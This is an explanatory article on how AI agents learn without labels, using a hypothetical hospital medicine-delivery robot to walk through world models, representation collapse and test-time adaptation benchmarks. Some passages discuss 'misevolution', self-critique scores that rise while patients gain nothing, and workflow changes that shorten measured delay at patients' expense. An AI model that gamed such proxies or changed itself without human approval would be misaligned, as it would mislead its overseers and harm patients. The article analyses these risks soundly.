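# Learning without labelled data in AI agents: continual adaptation and the risks of unsupervised self-improvement

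## What learning without labels means for an agent

An AI system learns without labels when it improves using data that nobody has labelled. A label is a correct answer or a rating that a person supplies for a particular piece of data. For example, a radiologist writes "pneumonia" beside a chest X-ray, or a nurse marks a delivery as "wrong room". Labelling takes time and money, and nobody will ever label most of the data a system encounters once it is in use.

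The lack of labels matters more for an agent than for a program that sorts X-rays. An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and acts over many steps towards a goal. Its mistakes change what it sees next. For example, a robot that takes a wrong turn ends up in a corridor it would otherwise never have entered. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, which consists of simple connected units, with a number called a weight on each connection. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that each weight sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another, and that the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network does something useful.

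The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines several kinds of machine learning in its glossary of AI terms. Supervised learning uses labelled training data. Unsupervised learning looks for hidden patterns in unlabelled data, for instance by sorting photographs of corridors into unnamed groups. Self-supervised learning also starts from unlabelled data, but the algorithm takes targets from the data, such as a covered part of an image or the next frame of a video, and predicts them. Some researchers count this as a branch of unsupervised learning, which is reasonable because no person supplies the answers in either. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward.

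Reinforcement learning is hard to place in that list because the name describes how a system learns but doesn't specify where the reward comes from. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome was, and it can come from a person, a program or the model itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these sources by using reinforcement learning to train the same small language model on the same mathematics problems twice. One run rewarded the model for matching the known answer, which requires labels, and the other rewarded it for matching the most common answer among its own attempts, which doesn't.

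Distribution shift is a difference between the data an agent was trained on and the data it encounters in use. It explains why people want an agent to keep learning after its first training. The FDA uses the related term "data drift" for a change in a deployed model's inputs over time. The medical causes it lists are ordinary ones, such as differences in practices and patients, diseases that come and go, and changes in how staff collect data.

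### One robot, two hospitals

Suppose a company builds a robot that brings medicine and water to patients. Engineers train it in a hospital with wide corridors, a central pharmacy and mostly younger patients recovering from surgery. The nurses there like water to arrive shortly before the tablets. The company then moves the robot to a second hospital, where the corridors are narrow, the lifts fill up at breakfast and each ward keeps its own medicine store. Many of the patients are old, and some must not drink before an operation. Nobody tells the robot which of its actions were right.

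The robot is imagined, but it closely resembles Moxi, a hospital robot made by Diligent Robotics. The Robot Report says Moxi is in more than 25 US hospitals. It carries supplies, samples and medication, and so far it deals mainly with staff. Elevator World's *Moxi Autonomous Robot Completes 1 Million Deliveries* reports that the company is looking into having it bring pillows or water to patients, so the imagined robot goes one step beyond current practice. The number of robots varies by hospital. CBS News reports three at the 900-bed Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and eight at a 528-bed hospital in Rochester, New York.

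In IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals*, the company recalls that one trial hospital was eager to have water brought to patients every day before their medication, while other hospitals thought this was merely nice to have. Moving a robot to another hospital therefore changes the pictures its camera takes and can also change what counts as a good delivery. The robot can learn about narrow corridors by driving through them, but it can't learn from corridor footage that a particular ward wants the tablets first. Much of the difficulty of learning without labels comes from changes in what counts as a good result.

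### Where a signal can come from

An agent that learns without labels needs some other signal to favour one behaviour over another. That signal can come from four sources: structure in the data, the model's own confidence, outcomes that a program or sensor can check, and people's behaviour. He et al. cover the first three in their classification of label-free rewards for language models. They call a reward "intrinsic" if it comes from the model's own outputs and "external" if it comes from unlabelled data or a checking procedure. Their scheme leaves out people's behaviour, but an agent that works among people can hardly do without that signal.

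The easiest training signal to obtain comes from structure in the data. A recording contains its own answers because it includes what happened next. The same is true of text, and one method that He and colleagues describe rewards a language model for each correct prediction of the next word fragment in unlabelled text. The hospital robot could predict what its camera will show after it turns left, then turn left and compare. People still choose what it predicts and how to count an error. If engineers penalise every wrong pixel equally, training will improve the network's predictions of reflections in a polished floor more than its predictions of a small, slow patient with a walking frame. Even a perfect prediction of what will happen also gives the robot no information about whether it should happen.

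A model can be trained on its own confidence, without outside evidence. The training procedure either rewards answers to which the model gives a high probability, or samples many answers to the same question and rewards the most common one. In both cases, people have assumed that confident or consistent answers tend to be correct. People also decide which answers count as the same. He and colleagues point out that voting suits mathematics, where a final number is easy to extract and compare, but that many general tasks have no such criterion. For example, it is not obvious how to use voting to choose among fifty proposed routes through a ward.

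Researchers disagree about whether voting is an intrinsic or external reward. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as external, alongside feedback from the environment. The intrinsic label fits better because all the votes come from one set of weights. If the robot has learned to read the sign for ward 6 as ward 8, fifty samples will probably share the error, and the count will look like strong agreement.

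Checkable outcomes are useful for learning because checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. For example, a computer can run a set of tests in a moment, but writing a program that passes them takes skill. According to He and colleagues, such a check does not get worse as the model gets better, because a compiler's result does not depend on the model's opinion. A hospital version could use the badge information that the Moxi robot already collects to make sure each delivery reaches the right place, as Elevator World describes. A matching badge is a decent external check, meaning a test of an outcome that does not depend on the model's own opinion, but people still decided that a scan counts as success. The scan confirms who took the medicine from the drawer, so an agent that learns from scans alone gets no feedback on whether the patient swallowed it.

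The remaining source of feedback is people's behaviour. A nurse who keeps turning a robot back at the same door gives it information without filling in a form, and so does a patient who pushes a cup away. The American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses* describes Moxi as continuously adapting to hospital workflows by learning from the humans it meets, but this is a trade association's description of a product and doesn't measure how much the robot learns this way. Behaviour also has to be interpreted. An untouched cup could mean that the patient dislikes water or that he is asleep, so engineers have to write an interpretation into the system or choose a method that will infer one.

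Unsupervised learning still depends on human design. He and colleagues define their setting as learning from stand-in rewards "derived without relying on human efforts", which is too strong, because people always choose the objective (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower), the network's architecture, and the checks. Sometimes people have even written the answers. One method that He and colleagues count as unsupervised collects question-and-answer material from the open web and turns it into multiple-choice form so that a program can mark it. Nobody labels anything for the project, but presumably somebody once wrote those answers.

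Label-free learning removes the person who judges each case and moves the human effort to the initial design. This makes some errors worse, because a badly chosen objective skews every update the agent makes, while a wrong label spoils only one example, which the others may outweigh.

### What can change inside the agent

People tend to picture learning as a change in the weights. An agent has other parts that can change, and a short formula covers them all. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, set it out, building on Gao and colleagues, in order to study how self-improvement goes wrong. They write the policy as π_θ, where θ stands for everything about the agent that may change:

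θ = (M, mem, T, W)

- M is the model, the network with its weights.
- mem is the memory, a store of past experience that the agent consults when it acts.
- T is the set of tools: programs, devices and services that the agent can call.
- W is the workflow, the order of steps and, where several models work together, the division of labour among them.

The agent takes on a task and leaves behind a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_k). This is a log in which each s is a situation and each a is the action that the agent took in it. It then receives feedback, r, either from the environment or from an internal measure such as its own critique of its work. An update rule f takes the current agent, the log and the feedback, and returns the next version of the agent:

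θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here i indexes the tasks. The designer wants a rule f that maximizes total usefulness over all tasks, where u(τ, r) scores each task from its log τ and its feedback r.

For example, the robot starts its 41st delivery in the new hospital at the medicine store (s₀) and drives to the east lift (a₀). It finds a queue of beds there (s₁) and waits (a₁). After some further steps it hands over the water, and then the tablets, twelve minutes late (s_k). A clock provides the feedback, r₄₁ = −12. Suppose f then adds a note to the memory saying that the east lift is full between seven and eight, so the robot should take the west one. The 42nd delivery then begins with θ₄₂ = (M, mem′, T, W), where only the memory has changed.

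The same log and number could have led to other updates. A training step on the weights would turn M into M′ and make the robot slightly less likely to use that lift, along with other changes that are hard to list. The agent could add a tool by writing a small program that checks the lift controller for queues. Or it could change the workflow and deliver the tablets before the water. That would shorten the measured delay in every ward, but it would be a mistake in any ward where patients need the water to swallow the tablets. r₄₁ can't be used to distinguish these cases, since the clock measures only delay.

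The formula lists the parts of an agent that can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the changes help. It puts no limit on what f may alter, and the usefulness score u depends only on the log and the feedback. If the feedback comes from the agent's own critique, the total can rise while the patients are no better off. Shao and colleagues call harmful change of this kind misevolution, and they tested for it in each of the four components.

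Gao and colleagues count an update as learning only if it comes from the agent's own experience and has a persistent effect on its policy. A detour around a spilled drink is therefore not learning unless it changes how the agent acts afterwards. They also distinguish changes made during a task from changes made between tasks. Shao and colleagues' formula describes changes between tasks, with one update after each finished delivery.

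Researchers agree less on how much of this the agent must do by itself. Gao and colleagues ask for some self-initiated exploration or learning, but they set no rigid threshold and call full autonomy an aspiration rather than the norm. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is stricter and requires the agent itself to decide when to change and what to modify, without a person approving each step. A robot whose engineers review its notes every Friday and approve a few would not meet the stricter definition, though most hospitals may prefer such a robot.

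### Adapting, learning continually, and building successors

Three different activities get called "self-improving AI", and arguments go wrong when evidence about one of them serves as evidence about another.

An agent can adapt once to a new place. *The Batch*-style summaries of robot deployments often mean no more than this.

*Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a short news item, reports that Moxi spends its first weeks in a hospital learning the building's layout, including the lifts and room numbers. After such a period, the makers can stop the learning, test the result and leave it unchanged. The FDA calls such a model "locked", meaning that it gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use.

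Continual learning has no such end point. The FDA defines it as the ability to take in new data or experience over time while retaining what the model already knew, and retention is the hard part. A robot that learns the new hospital's lifts but forgets how to pass a wheelchair has got worse. Testing is harder too, because a result describes only the version tested, and the robot on the ward next month will be a different version. Diligent claims something close to this for its newest robot in an announcement carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, *Diligent Begins Rolling Out Moxi 2.0 Delivery Robot for Hospitals*, which describes a model that learns from the whole fleet and "improves continually with every deployment". That could mean robots that change on the ward or new software from headquarters every few months, and the difference matters a lot to a hospital. Transformer reported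 in early 2026 that developers of general-purpose language models, at least, freeze the weights at release.

AI systems that do research on their successors are a separate matter. Such a system writes code and runs experiments in a laboratory to help produce a different, later model, whereas the hospital robot's note about the east lift does not produce a new generation of robots. The improvement is in the later model, and the people who run the laboratory decide whether to build and release it.

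Some cases are hard to place on one side of the border. Gao and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code, and they place self-evolving agents on a path towards a hypothetical artificial superintelligence. In the terms of the formula, an agent that edits its own code is changing its tools and its workflow, and the question is the same as for the robot, namely what evidence it had that the change was an improvement. How quickly laboratories can automate their own research depends on experiments, computing power and staff, so a robot finding a quicker lift isn't evidence that this will be fast or slow.

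## Learning by predicting what will happen next

In self-supervised learning, a computer trains a network on raw recordings, such as video from the hospital robot's camera, by repeating four steps, often millions of times:

1. Hide part of the recording, for instance by blanking out patches of a clip or holding back the next second.
2. Have the network predict the hidden part from the rest.
3. Compare the prediction with the recording and express the difference as one number, the loss.
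4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller.

The last step updates each weight w by the rule w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w. The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss L changes as w increases. The learning rate η, such as 0.0005, keeps each update small. Engineers call each update a gradient step.

The obvious way to compare a prediction with a recording is pixel by pixel. If xᵢ is the true brightness of pixel i, x̂ᵢ is the predicted brightness and N is the number of pixels, the loss is

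L_pixel = (1/N) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

This loss counts all pixels equally, which is why reflections in a polished floor can outweigh a distant patient with a walking frame.

An alternative is to predict a summary of the picture. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a clip into a list of numbers, called a representation or a code, and the prediction then concerns the code of the hidden part. Yann LeCun proposed a design of this type in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, train a video model at Meta with the loss

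L_code = ‖P(m, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here y is the full clip, x is the same clip with patches missing, and m marks where the gaps are. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the bars with the small 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. Ē and sg guard against a failure explained in the next few paragraphs.

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a way for a model to learn what is "predictable and relevant" about the future. "Predictable" is fair, but nothing in the formula refers to relevance. A ceiling fan turning at a steady speed is highly predictable, and an encoder may well use part of its representation to encode the fan's motion even if the fan is irrelevant.

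### When every input gets the same code

When a network predicts pixels, the recording fixes the target, but when it predicts codes, it produces the target as well as the prediction, so training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict. The easiest target is a constant. In what researchers call representation collapse, the encoder gives every input the same code, such as (0, 0, 0). The predictor then only has to output (0, 0, 0) for the loss to be zero, but an empty corridor has the same code as a corridor with a patient lying on the floor.

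Ē and sg in the formula are one remedy. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights θ̄ trail behind the encoder's own weights θ:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

(This m is a number just below 1 and has nothing to do with the gaps.) With m = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way at each step. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the training step treat the target as a fixed number, so the step moves the prediction towards the target, and the target changes only through its slow drift. This remedy makes collapse hard to reach, although a constant code would still have zero loss.

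*VICReg* (2021) does make it expensive. The method takes a batch of inputs and checks how much each of the d numbers in the code varies across the batch. If Var(zⱼ) is the variance of the number in position j, the penalty is

v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + 0.0001))

If all the codes are identical, VICReg's variance penalty is 0.99 for every position. The penalty falls to about 0.6 for a position with a standard deviation of 0.4, and to 0 for one with a standard deviation of 1 or more. An encoder could still avoid this penalty by writing the same varying number in every position, so VICReg also penalises positions that vary together. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead pushes the codes as a whole towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Its loss has one setting to tune, compared with six for the nearest comparable method.

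These remedies preserve broad statistics such as variance, but the encoder may still lose information about what an action changes. For example, the robot's codes might vary a lot with the lighting but hardly at all with whether its medicine drawer is open. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses this weakness.

### Trying out actions in a world model

A network that only predicts video is a spectator. A world model also takes the agent's action as an input and predicts the next code from the current one:

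ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

Feeding the prediction back into f gives the step after that, so a computer can work out an imagined future for any sequence of actions without moving the robot. To choose between these futures the planner needs a goal, usually a picture of the desired scene, which the encoder turns into a code z_g. Assran and colleagues score a sequence of T actions by how far its imagined end lies from the goal:

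J(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁

The planner samples hundreds of action sequences at random, keeps the ones with the lowest J, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action, then looks again and makes a new plan. It discards the rest of the old plan because each predicted step builds on the one before, so errors accumulate and the later steps are the least reliable.

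A small example shows the arithmetic. The hospital robot stands at a junction and has to reach a ward door 20 metres to the east. To keep things short, let the code be just two numbers, metres east and metres north, so that the robot is at (0, 0) and the goal is (20, 0). A narrow corridor leads straight to the door. A wide one makes a loop of 5 metres north, 20 east and 5 south. One action lasts ten seconds, and the model, which learned in the old hospital, predicts 10 metres of progress per action in either corridor. The planner looks two actions ahead:

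- In the narrow corridor the robot would reach (20, 0), at a distance of 0 from the goal.
- In the wide corridor it would reach (15, 5), at a distance of 5 + 5 = 10.

The robot enters the narrow corridor, gets stuck behind a queue of beds and moves only 2 metres in ten seconds. The model predicted (10, 0), but the robot is at (2, 0). That 8-metre error provides a training signal without anyone having to label data.

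A frozen model would go on predicting 10 metres per action, and the robot would stay behind the beds. Suppose an update corrects the model completely, so that it predicts 2 metres per action behind the queue. Two more actions there would take the robot to (6, 0), which is 14 metres from the goal. The way back is clear, so the robot could instead use those two actions to return 2 metres, go 5 north and then 13 east, ending at (13, 5), which is 7 + 5 = 12 metres from the goal. Because the detour ends closer to the goal, the robot turns round. It arrives about 42 seconds after it first set off, whereas staying in the queue would have taken 100 seconds.

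The size of the update matters too. If each update removed only half of the error, the model would next predict 6 metres per action, and the narrow corridor would score 6 against 12 for the detour. If we repeat the calculation for each later step, we find that the robot would never turn back.

### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested this kind of planning on real robots. They trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. Then they froze it and trained a separate predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of Franka robot arm recordings from the Droid dataset. Each action is seven numbers describing how the arm's hand moved, turned, and opened or closed between consecutive frames. For part of the loss, the predictor works from its own previous prediction, as it must when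 planning.

The team calls these recordings unlabelled because the training did not use any information about what the arm was meant to do or whether it succeeded. That is fair, but people steered the arm by remote control, so the recordings are full of sensible movements. The predictor would probably have learned much less about cups from 62 hours of random movement.

The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that takes actions into account, on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, and collected no training data there. Each arm had one ordinary camera and received its task as a picture of the goal. The team mainly compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, after fine-tuning Octo on all of Droid. The success rates below are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

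| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With so few trials, the difference between 70% and 75% is not meaningful, but the difference between 15% and 80% is too large to be luck. Surprisingly, the arm succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. In the pick-and-place task, it received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination, and switched between them on a fixed timetable. For grasping, it had only one picture. That help from people may explain much of the gap, and it suggests that the planner would struggle to break a long task into stages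 by itself.

The team also planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, after fine-tuning it on the same data. In the second laboratory, Cosmos failed to pick up and place the cup in every trial, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many action sequences. Cosmos also works through a compressed code, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate predicting pixels from predicting codes, but it does show how slow it is to plan by generating video. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC is still slow, since the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task take nearly five minutes of computing.

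The model was also sensitive to camera position, because it has to infer from the picture which direction each movement command refers to. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked. This sensitivity would be a serious obstacle for a delivery robot, whose camera moves with it. The experiment is good evidence that a world model can carry over to an unfamiliar room, but because the weights stayed fixed throughout the tests, it provides no evidence about whether the model can keep learning there.

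### Learning after the move

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, had already tried to let a policy keep learning in a new setting without rewards. They trained it in simulation with rewards and gave it an extra task at the same time, which was to look at the images before and after an action and work out what the action was. The loss for this task is

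L = ℓ(aₜ, πₛ(πₑ(sₜ), πₑ(sₜ₊₁)))

where sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the two images, πₑ is the part of the network that extracts features from an image, πₛ estimates the action from the features, and ℓ measures how far the estimate is from the true action aₜ. In the new setting there are no rewards, but the robot still has a record of what it just did, so it can go on practising the extra task with one gradient step after each action. The policy uses the same features, so its behaviour changes as well. This choice of task also avoids the constant code, because two identical codes contain no clue about which way the arm moved.

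The method improved results in 31 of 36 test environments. On a real robot arm that had learned only in simulation, the success rate for pushing a cube to a target rose from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth, and from 72% to 84% under disco lights, with 25 runs in each condition. In a maze game with altered lighting, however, adapting with the same extra task lowered the average score from 239 to −460. Hansen and colleagues then used a different task, in which the network predicts how far an image has been rotated, and adaptation raised the score from −84 to 312. They could use the game's score to tell which task suited the maze, but a robot on a hospital ward has no such score.

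Some later methods adapt a network in use by making it more certain of its own outputs, which is called entropy minimisation, but others still rely on prediction. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) puts the update inside the planning loop, much as in the corridor example. The agent plans, acts, compares the new code with the predicted one, takes a single gradient step on a small part of the network and plans again. The experiment closest to entering a new building uses simulated mazes, with 25 layouts for training and five others for testing. With one of the two planners tested, the frozen model reached 53.3% of its goals in the unfamiliar mazes. Updating the last layers of the encoder and the predictor raised this to 66.0%, and updating the predictor's first layer instead of its last raised it to 78.7%.

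Wang and colleagues restored the original weights after every episode, so a bad update couldn't do lasting harm, but nothing the agent learned in one maze attempt helped it in the next. The original training also limited what a few small updates could achieve. For example, when the team turned the model's predictions back into pictures, an unfamiliar red block could come out grey, the colour of the block in the training data.

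In *WorldAgen* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm practises in a new scene before attempting tasks there. The arm moves at random, and the network trains on predicting the resulting images while the part that outputs actions stays frozen. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which an arm attempts five instructions in a row, this practice raised the average number completed from 3.87 to 3.93. On LIBERO, another benchmark, it raised success from 75.5% to 79.0%. Image prediction helped far more during the original training, where a version without it completed only 2.96 CALVIN instructions on average. Extra practice data eventually stopped helping, and the team suspects that the network was getting better at generating images at the expense of acting.

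All these 2026 gains come from simulation. Wan and colleagues added random noise to the simulated images to imitate real conditions, but the result is still very different from a crowded ward. Random movement is also harmless in a simulator, whereas no hospital would let a robot experiment with its arm beside a bed. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026), a position paper on robots that work far from any engineer, similarly warns that one untested behaviour could disable the machine. It treats world models as a promising way to test behaviour without physical risk, and cites DayDreamer, an earlier system that learned on physical robots with much less practice than conventional methods needed. However, the model has to stay accurate as conditions change, and the robot depends on it most just after a change.

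Better predictions don't always lead to better choices, either. In *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) say this happens because an agent only collects data about the actions it takes. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that the wide corridor ends at a locked door. The robot stays behind the beds, its predictions about the queue become perfect and the loss falls to zero. The error about the door is never corrected because the robot never goes down the wide corridor.

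Their remedy adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_pred + α · L_plan

L_pred is the usual prediction error. L_plan is the average distance from the goal in the planner's imagined futures, and α sets its weight. Lowering L_plan biases the model towards predicting that its candidate plans will work. The robot then tries one of these plans, and either it reaches the goal or the failed attempt provides data that corrects the model. When the team updated only the predictor, training on L_pred alone raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points over the frozen model across eight altered settings, and training on the combined loss raised it by 13.5 points.

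Both versions lowered the success rate in TwoRoom, a simple navigation task. With distorted images, the frozen model succeeded in 61.0% of attempts, compared with 57.6% for prediction-only adaptation and 57.2% for the combined loss. Mete and colleagues have no explanation for this yet. Deliberate optimism also seems risky for a hospital robot, which might test its model by pushing on the door of an isolation room.

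### What prediction leaves out

In the planning formula, people's wishes enter only through z_g, the code of the goal, and the rest is prediction. The planner will use the same world model to look for a way to put a full cup on a bedside table or to take it away, depending on which picture it is given as the goal. Assran and colleagues trained on both failed and successful attempts without marking which was which. This was reasonable because a network can learn as much about gravity from a dropped cup as from one that arrives safely. But it also means that the robot can't learn from such video, however much there is, whether a particular patient should have a drink.

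Somebody therefore has to give the robot a goal, or the robot has to infer one from how people behave. Pictures are an awkward way to specify goals. A photograph of a cup beside some tablets doesn't show which should arrive first, and a photograph of a patient may not show that they must not drink before an operation. Assran and colleagues suggest that language would often be a more natural way to state a goal.

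The planner also treats a smaller distance between codes as a better outcome, but training doesn't guarantee that it is. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) examines codes from networks trained with a slowly updated target, VICReg or LeWorldModel. All three methods avoided collapse, but their codes mixed tipped cups with upright ones, which are opposite results for a robot carrying water. In a simulated task of getting past a cliff, an agent that always took the step that seemed to bring it closest to the goal reached no goals with LeWorldModel's codes and fell in 64% of runs. With the paper's new method, it reached 87% of goals and never fell. These figures come from the new method's developers and need an independent check. The fault itself is plausible, since a straight line towards a goal can lead over an edge. A world model might predict the fall perfectly, but the planner will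 avoid it only if the distance measure or an added rule makes falling count as a bad result.

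## Adjusting a trained network to unfamiliar inputs

A robot that predicts its next camera image can soon compare the prediction with the real thing. The network that recognises objects gets no such check. It takes a picture, gives each possible answer a probability, for instance 0.7 for "door open" and 0.3 for "door closed", and moves on to the next picture. Test-time adaptation changes a network like this while it is in use, from the unlabelled inputs it receives. The procedure is a short loop:

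1. Receive a batch of inputs, such as 64 camera frames.
2. Compute the probabilities for each frame and act on them straight away.
3. Compute a loss from those same probabilities.
4. Change a small part of the network by one gradient step that lowers the loss.
5. Keep the changed weights and go on to the next batch.

The difficult choice is the loss in step 3, because there is neither a label nor a next frame to compare with. The most common answer is entropy, a measure of how undecided the network is. If p_c is the probability of class c, then

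H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats. Tent, a method from 2021, adapts a network by reducing H, on the assumption that a more decisive network will usually be more accurate.

For the door, probabilities of 0.7 for open and 0.3 for closed give an entropy of about 0.61 nats. An update that moves them to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy to about 0.33. This improves the prediction if the door is open. If the door is closed, the entropy falls by the same amount, but the probability of the right answer drops from 0.3 to 0.1.

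A little calculus shows why. Let p be the probability of "open" and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when "open" is ahead and negative when "closed" is ahead. The derivative of the entropy is dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p), so a gradient step with learning rate η gives

z ← z + η·z·p(1 − p)

The step always moves z further from zero without changing its sign. The formula does not include the real state of the door.

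### What Tent changes

Tent alters less than 1% of the weights. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal g:

ĝ = γ·(g − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are ordinary weights. Normally μ and σ come from the training data. Tent computes them from the current batch instead, then adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy.

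Suppose one signal in the network responds to bright edges. In the old hospital it averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and in a dimmer ward it averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A door frame in the dim ward produces a value of 4. This is below average under the old statistics, (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, but above average under the new ones, (4 − 3)/1 = 1. Switching to the new statistics does not require guessing what the picture shows.

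This correction seems to account for most of Tent's benefit. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and noise. An unadapted network gets 43.5% of them wrong. New values of μ and σ alone cut the error to 20.4%, compared with 20.7% for Tent. On ImageNet-C, which has a thousand classes, the three error rates are 82.0%, 65.2% and 62.5%, so the entropy step does help there.

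Recomputing the statistics can bias the network when the frames in a batch are too alike. If the robot spends a minute behind a bed, every frame in the batch shows the bed, and the layer subtracts part of the bed's signal as if it were a change in the lighting. Maharana and colleagues note that consecutive frames from a moving camera often cause this bias. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, have no batch normalisation layers. On street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, one such network scored 56.7% on a measure of overlap with the correct outlines without adaptation, and 54.2% with Tent.

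### Drift over long streams

A network that confidently labels every picture "door open" is useless, yet its entropy is zero, the best possible score. Enough updates can lead a network towards this state, which resembles the constant code in self-supervised learning. Mistakes also compound, because each update changes the predictions that drive the next one. According to Maharana and colleagues, Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds through the 15 kinds of damage, which is worse than never adapting.

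CoTTA, from 2022, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, to try to slow this down. Gradient steps update the student, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, like the copy of the encoder in V-JEPA 2. The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. If the original network had low confidence in its prediction for an image, the target is the teacher's average output over several altered copies of that image. After every step, CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values, so each weight is restored about once every thousand steps on average.

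EATA, also from 2022, is more selective about the images used for learning. It skips every image whose entropy is above 0.4·ln C, where C is the number of classes, and gives more weight to images far below that threshold. With two classes the threshold would be 0.28 nats, so EATA would skip the door at 0.7 and learn only from images in which one answer had more than about 92% of the probability. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, and it penalises changes in the network's weights from their starting values. The entropy threshold filters out uncertain mistakes, but confident mistakes pass it and get extra weight.

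Earlier tests were too short to show how well these remedies work. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions, in which one kind of image damage gradually changes into another, as fog might turn to rain. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous standard test. The team chose the mixtures of damage so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays level throughout. Any fall in an adapting network's accuracy therefore comes from the adaptation, not from harder images.

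The RDumb paper compared the published methods with a deliberately crude one, also called RDumb. This method selects images as EATA does but omits the penalty on changing weights (a variant called ETA), and it restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. The figures are the percentages of images that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
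| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New μ and σ only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues say that a method has collapsed once it is less accurate than the unadapted network, which is a broader use of the word than the usual one of degenerate outputs. Among the earlier methods that learn by gradient steps, only EATA avoided this at all three levels. The most telling rows are ETA and RDumb, which differ only in the resets. At medium difficulty the resets raise accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. CoTTA restores its weights at the same average rate, but it does so a few at a time, into a network whose other weights have already drifted. (It also uses a different loss, so the resets may not explain the whole gap.)

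EATA came close to RDumb. Across nine network architectures at medium difficulty, RDumb was ahead on seven and practically level with EATA on the other two. On one vision transformer, though, EATA scored 38.5%, below both the unadapted network (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%). Recomputing μ and σ without any learning is simpler than Tent, CoTTA and ETA, but it beat all three at every difficulty level.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, and that a single fixed interval between resets is unlikely to suit every situation. It also notes that Press and colleagues tested only on artificially damaged images. These criticisms are fair, but the paper's alternative method achieves "comparable performance", though it doesn't require anyone to choose an interval. A hospital might well prefer a drop in accuracy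 that it can schedule overnight, while the robot is charging, to a decline that nobody notices for lack of labels.

The survey by Maharana and colleagues does not settle whether methods developed since 2023 beat RDumb, because it defines its setting as one without full resets and its comparison tables include no reset baseline. Maharana and colleagues find that teacher-student methods are the most consistently accurate but use roughly twice the memory, and that long-term use requires some explicit protection against forgetting, such as restoring weights. The best method reduces the error on CIFAR-10-C to 12.6%. They acknowledge that most of the tests present the same 15 kinds of image corruption in a fixed order, and that the strong results of teacher-student methods depend partly on large, well-mixed batches of 200 images, which a robot on a hospital ward would not get.

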